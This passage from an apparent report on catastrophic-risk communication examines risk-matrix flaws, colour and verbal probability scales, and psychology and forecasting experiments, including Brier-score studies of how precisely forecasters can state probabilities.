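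As a result, on an evenly divided 3×3 grid, any event with a chance below 33% is green, even human extinction. On a 5×5 grid that Krisper reproduces, everything below 40% is green. The proof is fine, but the bands are useless for rare catastrophes because a single row contains both 0.001% and 30%. A matrix for rare disasters needs bands that grow by multiplication, as the UK register's do. Vatanpour and colleagues report that another critic, Levine, recommended logarithmic scales for the same reason. Even then, the lowest band usually has no lower limit, so officials who color its most severe cell red must also rate a one-in-a-billion chance red.

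Few matrix designers seem to follow Cox's rules. A review in JPT, an oil-industry magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had matrices with inconsistent colors, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

### How often a matrix gives the wrong answer

Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Even the only permissible coloring of a 3×3 grid does little better. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, the chance that a random pair has one red and one green member is 10 in 81, or about 12%. Every other pair shares a color or includes a yellow hazard, so the colors alone don't guarantee which risk is larger.

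Real hazards are not spread evenly across a matrix, and Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events tend to be rarer. Take a 2×2 grid that divides each axis at 0.5, where risks low on both axes count as low and risks high on only one count as medium. Suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low, and its size (frequency times severity) is 0.14. One with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 is medium, but its size is only 0.09. Every medium risk is then smaller than every low risk, so guessing at random whether a low or a medium risk is larger would be more accurate than relying on the colors.

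Many catastrophes have this pattern to some degree, since large asteroids are rarer than small ones and world wars are rarer than border clashes. Vatanpour and colleagues add that good risk management also creates the pattern by making the most harmful events rare. If more severe hazards were also more frequent, they would line up from the green corner to the red one, and the colors would work much better.

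Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood, recorded between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The green cells included risks that differed a thousandfold, which confirmed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating. But no real infection was rated higher than one with a larger risk. The researchers found reversals only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these generated infections, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The severity scores, which ran from 10 to 100,000, were also the researchers' own judgments. The study shows that Cox's problem can arise with realistic numbers, but it is weak evidence about how often it does.

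### A reversal

Krisper repeats an example from Cox about a US military safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under the standard, both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce is a negligible spill and 10 pounds is at least a marginal one. The small spills therefore rate "medium" and the weekly spill "high", even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel.

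The same thing can happen with global catastrophes. Suppose that on a government's grid, "low" likelihood means below 1% and "medium" means 1–10%, while "high" severity means 10 to 100 million deaths and "extreme" means more than 100 million. Here are two imaginary risks:

| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Cell | Color | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.1% | 110 million | Low likelihood, extreme severity | Red | 110,000 |
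| Risk B | 9% | 90 million | Medium likelihood, high severity | Amber | 8.1 million |

B is 90 times as likely as A, and A would kill only 1.2 times as many people, so B's expected deaths are about 74 times A's. Yet A has the worse color, because the grid shows each of these differences as a single step and the officials who colored it gave more weight to the step in severity.

Governments can reasonably worry about enormous disasters more than in proportion to the deaths, but this justifies ranking A above B only if 110 million deaths are more than 90 times as bad as 90 million. That might be true if civilization would survive the smaller disaster and not the larger one, but the threshold for survival is very unlikely to fall at the round number chosen for the grid.

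The officials could follow Cox and make A's cell green, so that B would correctly outrank A. But a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths would then also be green, while a 1.1% chance of 11 million deaths would be amber, even though the green risk has 9 million expected deaths and the amber one has 121,000. This error is about as large as the original one, but in the opposite direction. Cox's first condition prevents mix-ups between red and green but not between green and amber. Narrower bands make the errors smaller, but no rectangular grid eliminates them.

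If officials know the chances and death tolls, they can avoid both errors by publishing them. But if they know only which bands the risks belong in, A's expected deaths could be anything from almost none to tens of millions, and B's could be anything from 100,000 to 10 million. Giving A and B different colors would then claim knowledge that officials don't have about which risk is worse.

### What defenders say

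Most defenses of matrices are about how they help the people who fill them in. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He still thinks they are useful because they start discussions, which may be worth more than the ratings, keep workshops on track, and display complicated information compactly. Vatanpour and colleagues don't want organizations to abandon matrices either. They say the results should inform decisions without determining them.

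Krisper would replace risk matrices with ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice for fuel leaks, but for a catastrophe with no past cases, it depends on someone having grounds for a distribution. Still, a good workshop discussion doesn't help an outsider who sees only the finished grid. Readers may also struggle with the grid. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, people who used a version designed to make comparisons easier, like the one in the UK's 2020 register, got 11 of 18 questions right.

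Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, try to repair the matrix instead. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, they aim for warnings that people can check. In their example for heavy rain in Sydney, a forecaster estimates the chances of more than 100, 150 and 200 mm and marks the matching likelihood band for each. The warning takes the most severe color among the marked cells. The bottom row never leads to a warning, because otherwise the city would always be under one.

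The categories overlap on purpose, so that "more than 100 mm" includes the worse outcomes. Suppose they didn't overlap, and a warning required at least a 10% chance in some category. A forecaster who gave 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rain would issue no warning, even though the chance of moderate rain or worse was 27%. Another who gave 11% to moderate rain and 0% to the rest would have to issue one. Compilers of national risk lists could make the same mistake by splitting nuclear war into several scenarios, each just below the threshold.

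### When a level loses nothing

Taggart and Wilke derive the line between two levels from the costs of being wrong, rather than choosing it for convenience. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed event costs *M*, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of the event is at least *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the line is at 1%.

The same rule applies to preventing a disaster, as with the city council's air-raid shelters. If a $1 billion safeguard would fully prevent a $100 billion loss, buying it needlessly wastes $1 billion, and going without it when the disaster comes leaves the government $99 billion worse off than buying it would have. So the safeguard is again worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1%.

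Suppose experts put the chance at 2–20%. The whole range is above 1%, so the government should buy the safeguard whether the experts publish the range or only the label "above the line". Narrowing the range to 8–9% would take more work without changing the decision. If the range is instead 0.1–10%, it doesn't settle the decision, and the experts could not honestly use either "above the line" or "below the line". They should publish the range or use a third label, such as "could be either".

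However, the label works this well for only one decision. If another government had to pay $5 billion for the same protection, its line would be at 5%, and it couldn't use the label. It would need the 2–20% range to see that the answer was open. The label also doesn't help divide a limited budget between two risks that are both above their lines. Cox similarly objected that nobody can allocate money effectively from a matrix's categories alone.

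Forecasts that use levels with stated thresholds can be scored. Under Taggart and Wilke's rule for a 1% threshold, a forecaster who says "above" gets a penalty of 0.01 if nothing happens, and one who says "below" gets 0.99 if the event occurs. The expected penalties are equal when the chance is exactly 1%, so forecasters do best by reporting the side they believe. This is an advantage over ranges, which have no scoring rule of this kind. But a scoring record builds up far more slowly for forecasts of the end of civilization than for weather forecasts.

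### Grading a risk by the prevention it needs

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, apply similar reasoning to human extinction. They think that experts can usually estimate such probabilities only to within a factor of ten at best. Their scale, published in the journal *Futures* in 2018, therefore has six colors with very wide bands, and each color has a matching level of effort:

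| Color | Chance of extinction in the next 100 years | Matching prevention effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | A very large asteroid |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public programs, such as a carbon tax | A supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
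| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | Failure to control AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | World War III about to begin |

For a risk with a known probability, this is an ordinal scale with a published key. Experts can also use the colors when nobody knows the probability. The online post *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale* says that the probabilities of the most serious risks, such as AI, are unknown but that the necessary level of prevention is known. Experts could then call AI a red risk without claiming to have measured its probability. The post's main argument is that prevention often doesn't depend much on the exact probability. People would need to do nearly the same things about an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth as about one with a 25% chance.

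The objection is that experts who choose a color this way are still judging how likely the event is, but nobody can see the judgment. The asteroid example doesn't answer this objection, because 5% and 25% are both far above the probability at which deflecting an asteroid is worthwhile. It shows only that precision is unnecessary when the whole range is on one side of that threshold. On the paper's scale, a 5% chance of an asteroid impact that kills everyone would be orange and a 25% chance red, two colors with very different prevention efforts.

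For AI the range is much wider. Turchin and Denkenberger write that expert estimates sometimes run from "inevitable" to "impossible". Going by the table, someone who thought the chance was 0.01% would ask for a major public program, not rationing. Experts can know that rationing is necessary only if they have already rejected that estimate.

Experts who disagree about a catastrophe's probability can agree more easily on inexpensive measures. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction counted as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A $1 billion research program that removed the danger would be worth funding if the chance of extinction was above 0.001%, so experts who disagreed about whether it was 0.1% or 10% could all support the program. If rationing cost $10 trillion and also removed the danger, the threshold would be 10%, and the same experts could disagree about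 whether to support it. Someone who thought extinction was far worse than losing a year's output, because it would also prevent all future generations, would set both thresholds much lower. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a color reflected a view about likelihood, the cost of prevention, how well prevention works or the value of future people.

Likelihood seems to have influenced the paper's rating for AI. One table puts AI in the row for a 1–10% chance, under the heading for the end of all life on Earth, whereas the key for red gives 10–100% for human extinction. The worse outcome may explain why AI is red at a lower probability, but a reader couldn't tell that from the word "red". The paper's stated reason for the rating is that people widely recognize AI as the most serious risk of this kind, which concerns its rank rather than the prevention it needs. The paper also says that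 AI would be purple if it were certain that strong AI would arrive within a century and would probably turn out badly.

The rating for nuclear war leaves out even more. The paper cites an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental full-scale war between the United States and Russia is between 0.02% and 7%. If that chance stayed the same every year, the chance over a century would be between 2% and more than 99%. The paper settles on around 10% for the century, but its "orange" rating doesn't show this range.

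Turchin and Denkenberger could meet most of the objection by publishing the probability threshold along with the color. If they wrote "Red, because we think the chance is above 10% and rationing is worth it at that level," people could dispute it by arguing that the chance is lower or that rationing isn't worth it at 10%. Experts unwilling to say that the chance is above 10% could still recommend the research program, whose threshold is ten thousand times lower.

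## Experiments on how people read words, colors and numbers

Publishing a probability threshold with each color, or a range with each word, answers the main objection to coarse formats if readers use the key. Psychologists have tested whether readers do, mostly with sentences about climate change and natural hazards. Many don't, and the choice of words also leads them to conclusions the writers never stated.

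### What readers hear in "very unlikely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's wording on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. One described a large, abrupt change in a major ocean circulation this century as "very unlikely". For each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, and then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

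One group had no guide to the words. Another could open the IPCC's table of official ranges at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the official range in the sentence, next to the word, and a fourth saw a narrower range there, inside the official one.

| Term | Official range | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
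| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no range, the volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely." A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

Access to the official table helped only a little. Among people who could open it, 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four terms fell entirely inside the official ranges, compared with 6.1% among people who couldn't. This is a strict test, because someone who took "very likely" to mean 85–99% would fail it. But about half of each group clearly misread "very unlikely", placing their whole range for it above 10%.

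Putting the range in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. People who saw the narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers notice how precise an author is. Even so, at least half of the people who saw a range put "very unlikely" at 17% or more.

Some drift toward the middle is inevitable on a scale that stops at 0%, because a careless reader of "5%" can err by at most 5 points downward but by up to 95 points upward. Carelessness alone seems unlikely to produce a median of 33%, though.

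The experiment had some flaws. The researchers reversed four sentences to balance the terms, which produced awkward wording, such as a claim that storms are "unlikely" not to become more intense. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the awkward wording probably doesn't explain the result. The first 79 volunteers could be assigned only to two of the four groups, those whose sentences didn't include ranges, so assignment was not fully random. Attitudes to climate change didn't consistently predict how people read the words, which suggests that most of the misreading wasn't political.

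Budescu and colleagues also noticed that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event was vague (the "most extreme" hot nights) than when it was exact (a contribution to sea level of no more than 4 meters). They advise defining the event precisely before giving its probability. People who disagree about a warning of "global catastrophe" may likewise disagree about what counts as one, and changing the word used for its probability wouldn't resolve that.

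### The same result in 17 languages

A later survey suggests that the problem isn't limited to one campus or to English. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing probability terms. Half of the experiment used the sentences as the IPCC prints them, with its table of the numerical range for each term, and the other half put the range next to the term in each sentence. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

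As before, adding the ranges brought the answers closer to the official meanings. It also made people's readings of the terms more similar across languages, which matters for a body whose readers include nearly every government. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the ranges doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

Budescu concludes that the IPCC should also change its definitions. He and other researchers calculated the cutoffs that best fitted what Americans said the words meant to them in daily life, then checked them against answers from Australia and the United Kingdom. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

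Defining "very unlikely" to match how people use it seems sensible for ordinary forecasts, but it would make the scale worse for catastrophes. People use the term for a much wider range than 0–10%, so the new definition would put even more probabilities under one label, and most answers would still be wrong.

Budescu's other suggestion is more useful here. He would let authors narrow the range whenever the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". A writer could then say "very unlikely (1–2%)", where the words would do little more than show which end of the scale is meant.

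Numeric ranges may work as well without the words. NATO's intelligence doctrine defines "unlikely" as 10–40% and "likely" as 60–90%. In an online experiment, about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States read an imaginary analyst's forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. Some saw only the word, some the word with its range and some only the range. Among those who saw only the word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. The two groups that saw ranges did much better, with no significant difference between them.

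About 11% of the people who saw only a word answered 50% with no margin on either side, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Giving this answer wasn't related to how good people were with numbers. Some may not connect words like "likely" with numbers.

### Senders prefer words and receivers prefer numbers

Many organizations use words to express uncertainty, even though numbers may be easier to understand. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) reviews research on a possible reason, which psychologists call the communication mode preference paradox. People prefer words when they have to state an uncertainty and numbers when they have to act on one.

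Senders have reasonable grounds for preferring words, which feel more natural and avoid false precision. Authors who disagree about the exact chance can often agree on "likely". Using a word also shows readers that no single value sums up the evidence. But Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers of IPCC reports often disagree about a word's meaning more than the authors disagreed about the probability, in which case the word exaggerates the uncertainty.

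Senders also have a self-serving reason to use vague words. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research by Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, among others, for the view that vagueness helps people keep their credibility after a forecast goes wrong.

Bodenberger and Thommes also tested how probability words affect decisions. They had 200 people in the UK draw lottery tickets that might win £2, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. Some people were told their chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as the matching IPCC word, such as "likely". People who were given words and understood them roughly as intended asked for less than people given numbers, by about 14 pence at a 50% chance and 23 pence at a 75% chance.

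The researchers attribute the effect to the ambiguity of the words, as in Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mixture of balls. Even people who guess the right number can't be sure they are right. But the experiment compared a vague word with an exact number, so it doesn't show whether people would have discounted a range of 66–100% just as much. Only 51 people received numbers, and before the researchers matched the groups, the differences were significant only at the 10% level. The effect may be real, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it.

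### When an "unlikely" event happens

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether using words protects a forecaster's credibility. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava from an eruption would travel 3.5 kilometers. The forecast used one of four wordings: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, then learned that the lava had gone farther than 3.5 kilometers and rated the expert again.

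The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, even though an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. The loss was greatest for "unlikely" and smallest for "20% likelihood", which also did significantly better than the word followed by the number. When readers judged how correct the forecast had been, "20% likelihood (unlikely)" did significantly better than "unlikely" alone. The IPCC-style solution of adding a range after the word helps people understand a forecast but may not protect the forecaster's credibility. Putting the number first might do both.

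The second experiment gave 243 participants forecasts about a flood or a forest fire. The forecaster who said "unlikely" again lost the most credibility, while those who said "20% likelihood" and "10–30% likelihood" lost about the same amount. The third experiment, with 246 participants, compared 20% with a wide range (10–30%) and a narrow one (15–25%), and again found no significant difference.

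This should reassure authors who hesitate to publish a range because it might look incompetent, although the third experiment had only about 80 people for each format and could have missed a small penalty for ranges. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found ranges more honest than single numbers, and other work in which people doubted the competence of whoever gave the range. In an experiment about a terrorist attack that a forecast had made seem improbable, people blamed the forecaster less if the forecast was a range instead of a single percentage.

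The format changed what people thought of the expert, but it made no significant difference to whether they would evacuate a city or, in the second experiment, to how much they would pay for home insurance. The evacuation question was a weak test of behavior because participants gave up nothing by choosing to evacuate, and many of them explained that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Forecasters who use words to protect themselves may therefore get the opposite effect, at least with "unlikely". In other work, the same team found no difference between formats when a "likely" event failed to happen.

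Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it happens. They also mention that numbers may make people think more carefully. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to repeat the experiment with a phrase such as "a chance", which draws attention to the event happening but isn't a number.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

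In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues studied what readers infer from this kind of phrase. They ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people, meaning they published their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. They did not test what happens after a forecast fails.

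In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK put "unlikely" at 19% on average and "a small probability" at 15%, which was not a significant difference. But when given "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because" to complete, 91% chose a reason against a flood, such as the distance to the river, compared with only 43% for "there is a small probability".

The phrases also changed how much agreement people saw among scientists. Participants imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist called a 3°C temperature rise "unlikely". Of them, 53% thought this scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist said "there is a small probability".

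Another of the experiments used statements attributed to the IPCC about warming of 3°C. About 200 of the 802 participants saw each version:

| Statement | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree (average) | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
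| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

These readers took the IPCC's likelihood terms as a sign of how much experts agreed, although the IPCC doesn't intend the terms to convey that. An IPCC author who wrote "unlikely" with high confidence could lead them to think scientists were divided.

However, the question may partly measure readers' own expectations. Someone who already expects 3°C of warming may assume that most scientists would reject the claim that it is unlikely. The last experiment, with 873 people, fits this explanation. For temperature, the wording affected perceived agreement when the projection assumed low emissions and so was below what people expected, but not significantly when it assumed high emissions. For winter rainfall in the UK, the wording had no significant effect on perceived agreement or evidence. The finding is therefore best established for events that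 readers think will probably happen.

The evidence on worry was inconsistent too. The four statements in the table made people about equally concerned, but in the last experiment "a small probability" made them more concerned than "unlikely" did. In an earlier computer game, people who learned that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than those who learned it had "a small probability".

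People put the probability of something "unlikely" at about 20%, but when asked for an example, they also often choose an outcome with no support in the data. In the second experiment, 481 people saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, and chose an amount to complete a sentence. Of those who had to say which rise was "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model projected, compared with 11% of those who had to say which rise was "a small possibility". People who had answered all the questions about the graph correctly chose an amount that no model projected just as often as the others.

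Juanchich and colleagues recommend using phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought" for outcomes that the evidence supports, and keeping "unlikely" for claims that people can put aside, such as the idea that current climate change is natural. This is good advice for warnings, but it shows that an author's choice of phrase can make an event seem more or less worth attention without changing its stated chance. Numbers can also have this effect, since 79% of readers took "10–33%" to be about the warming happening.

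### Grids, colors and symbols

Until recently, criticism of risk matrices was almost entirely theoretical. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, that used the five likelihood levels of the UK's National Risk Register.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, received information about imaginary floods in one of four forms:

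- a standard grid
- a grid with square cells
- a "logarithmic" grid, whose cells grew larger toward the high end of each axis
- a short paragraph of text with no grid

Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones about comparing risks. One harder question asked which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. A one-level drop from level 4 to level 3 might cut a flood's chance from 15% to 3%, a reduction of 12 percentage points, whereas a one-level drop from level 2 to level 1 might cut it from 0.6% to 0.1%, a reduction of half a point.

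The grid was not always better than a paragraph of text. This matters for governments that publish grids, because the usual defense of them is that people can take one in at a glance. The most helpful change, made only in the second experiment, was replacing the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps. Enlarging the cells helped less, and there was some sign that writing the percentages on the axes worked better than putting them in a separate key. The Winton Centre's results suggest that people make many mistakes even with a good grid.

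These participants were members of the public, but experts have trouble with multiplying scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly read those with multiplying scales on both axes.

The participants also had to choose between lowering a flood's likelihood by one level and lowering its impact by one level, at equal cost. They tended to prefer reducing the impact whichever design they saw, so a grid won't correct this tendency if officials share it.

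The trials varied labels, cell shapes and the position of the key. They don't show how people interpret a red cell, or whether people think two red risks are about equally bad. A reasonable guess is that colors have the same problems as "very unlikely", since a color doesn't suggest a number at all.

None of the experiments described here used the Doomsday Clock or any other symbolic indicator. Researchers could score people's reading of "very unlikely" against the range the IPCC had published for it. The Clock would be harder to test than a word or a grid because its settings have no published probability ranges, so no answer would be wrong. Researchers could still measure how widely people's answers differed, whether a move of four seconds changed them, and whether people trusted the Bulletin less after a quiet year. If the results for "a small probability" apply to images, a clock close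 to midnight would make people think about the catastrophe happening, regardless of how likely they thought it was.

### Chances below 1%

Most of these experiments tested chances between about 10% and 90%, while many estimates for global catastrophes are 1% or lower. The only direct evidence on tiny chances comes from Bodenberger and Thommes, who included the IPCC's term for 0–1%, "exceptionally unlikely". The median answer was 5%, the average was 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 95%.

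Suppose a journalist described the superforecasters' 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 as "exceptionally unlikely". The median reader in this experiment would take that to mean 5%, the nuclear specialists' estimate, and would miss the disagreement between the two groups. If scientists used the same term for a rarer event, with a chance of 1 in 100,000, that reader would overestimate the chance by a factor of 5,000.

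Replacing "unlikely" with "a small probability" wouldn't solve this. Readers may take the event more seriously, but they interpret the phrase as about 15%, which is 150 times too high for a 0.1% risk.

Numbers avoid this problem, but people don't necessarily respond to very small numbers in proportion. In the lottery experiment, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £2 was worth 2 pence on average, but both groups wanted about 75 pence for it, whether they had read "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely". The 1% may not have seemed believable, because people drew their ticket from an urn of ten, where even one winner would have meant a 10% chance. The similar prices therefore don't show that the format doesn't matter for tiny chances. Disbelief doesn't fully explain the high prices, though, because a ticket with a 10% chance would still be worth only 20 pence. People who scored higher on a test of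 numeracy asked for less, but still more than the ticket was worth.

The lottery also offered people money, whereas a catastrophe threatens them with a loss. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that people dislike ambiguous odds mainly when they stand to gain and the chance is moderate or high. People may react differently to ambiguity about a small chance of disaster, which the lottery didn't test.

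The results on credibility are the least likely to apply to unprecedented catastrophes. When an event happens after a forecast of 20%, readers have little reason to trust the forecaster less. Even if they suspected that the true chance was 40%, that is only twice the forecaster's figure. But if a forecaster said 0.1%, a critic said 10%, and the catastrophe happened, it would have been 100 times as probable on the critic's view. Readers would then be right to trust the forecaster much less, whether the forecast had been "0.1%" or "exceptionally unlikely".

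## How well numerical forecasts hold up, from ordinary events to extinction

Elections, coups and missile tests happen often enough for researchers to score thousands of forecasts about them and see how much precision the forecasters could justify. The results are fairly encouraging for ordinary events a few months away. Estimates of human extinction are much harder to assess, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which forecasters to trust.

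### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. If Assad goes, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If he stays, as he did, it is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

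Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.33 by saying 90%.

The score for a single forecast is mostly luck, so researchers average many scores. The average also depends on how hard the questions were, so comparing averages from different sets of questions can be misleading.

### What rounding costs

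Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score to test whether exact percentages are more informative than a few levels. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

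Everyone gave percentages. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and measured how much worse the scores became. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. They chose the bands to imitate how intelligence agencies write:

- **Two levels** imitate phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that a statement is probably true.
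- **Three levels** imitate low, moderate and high confidence, which many analysts treat as probabilities.
- **Seven levels** imitate a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". One version has equal bands. The version that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends has narrow bands at the two ends, such as 1–5% for "remote".

The table gives the average increase in the Brier score for each kind of rounding.

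| Group | Score before rounding | Seven levels (official bands) | Seven equal levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most from rounding. A superforecaster who says 2% about something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to two levels changes the 2% to 25% and the score to 0.0625, about 156 times worse. A few questions like this pull up the average loss, but the median loss for superforecasters with two levels was still 142%.

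Friedman and colleagues see these results as a reason to add numbers to the words. The results are also good evidence for a well-designed scale of words, since rounding to the official seven levels made the typical forecaster's score less than 1% worse. But this assumes that readers take each word to mean the middle of its band. The volunteers in Budescu's experiment who saw no range took "very unlikely", officially below 10%, to mean 33%. If the event didn't happen, a reader who had understood 5% would score 0.0025 and one who had understood 33% would score 0.109. Rounding loses little accuracy compared with misreading, which this test didn't measure.

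Most probability estimates for global catastrophe fall in the lowest of the seven equal bands, below 14%, where the effect of rounding depended on who was forecasting. Rounding superforecasters' estimates in this band to 7% made their scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3% worse but slightly improved the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily, it improved both the average and the median. Rounding apparently helped because many ordinary forecasters were too quick to say 0% or 1%.

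Even superforecasters could reliably use only about 11 equal levels on average, each about nine percentage points wide. The test can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. When the event doesn't happen, those two answers differ by only 0.0001 on the Brier score, and for the logarithmic score the researchers changed every 0% to 1%.

Education and numeracy had little to do with how well people used fine distinctions in probability once the researchers took overall accuracy into account. People with an hour of probability training did better, as did people who worked in teams. This undermines the idea that only specialists in numbers should give numerical forecasts.

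The forecasters were volunteers who answered questions worded precisely enough to settle, on average 76 days before each question closed. The benefits of precision were similar for shorter and longer periods within the data, but a forecast for 2100 made in 2022 covers a period about 375 times as long as that average.

### How well intelligence analysts do

Professionals have also done well on questions of this kind. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine values from 0/10 to 10/10, which were for internal use and did not appear in the finished reports. For example, they judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

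Of 1,514 forecasts with a clear outcome, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Researchers can split that score into parts:

- **Uncertainty, 0.240.** Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that frequency every time, would get this score.
- **Discrimination, 0.182.** This is the improvement from giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.
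- **Miscalibration, 0.016.** This is the penalty for stated probabilities that don't match how often the events happen.

The score is the first part minus the second plus the third, 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Discrimination removed about three quarters of the uncertainty. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts removed only about 20%, although their questions may have been harder.

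The analysts erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were even more cautious on difficult questions and on questions that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials.

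Mandel and Barnes found that they could mostly correct this by making the numbers more extreme, such as changing 7.5 out of 10 to 9. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5. But the same correction turns 1 out of 10 into 0, so the offensive war that the analysts thought very unlikely would be rated impossible, and officials might stop preparing for it. A correction that improves forecasts on average can therefore be dangerous for rare, catastrophic events. Even before the correction, the analysts' scale was too coarse for catastrophes because it had no value between 0 and 10%.

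Mandel and Barnes couldn't score some forecasts because the wording was too vague. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event clearly enough. Other forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" and "might". When Mandel and Barnes counted those words as 50%, the average score rose only to 0.097, so leaving those forecasts out doesn't explain the good result.

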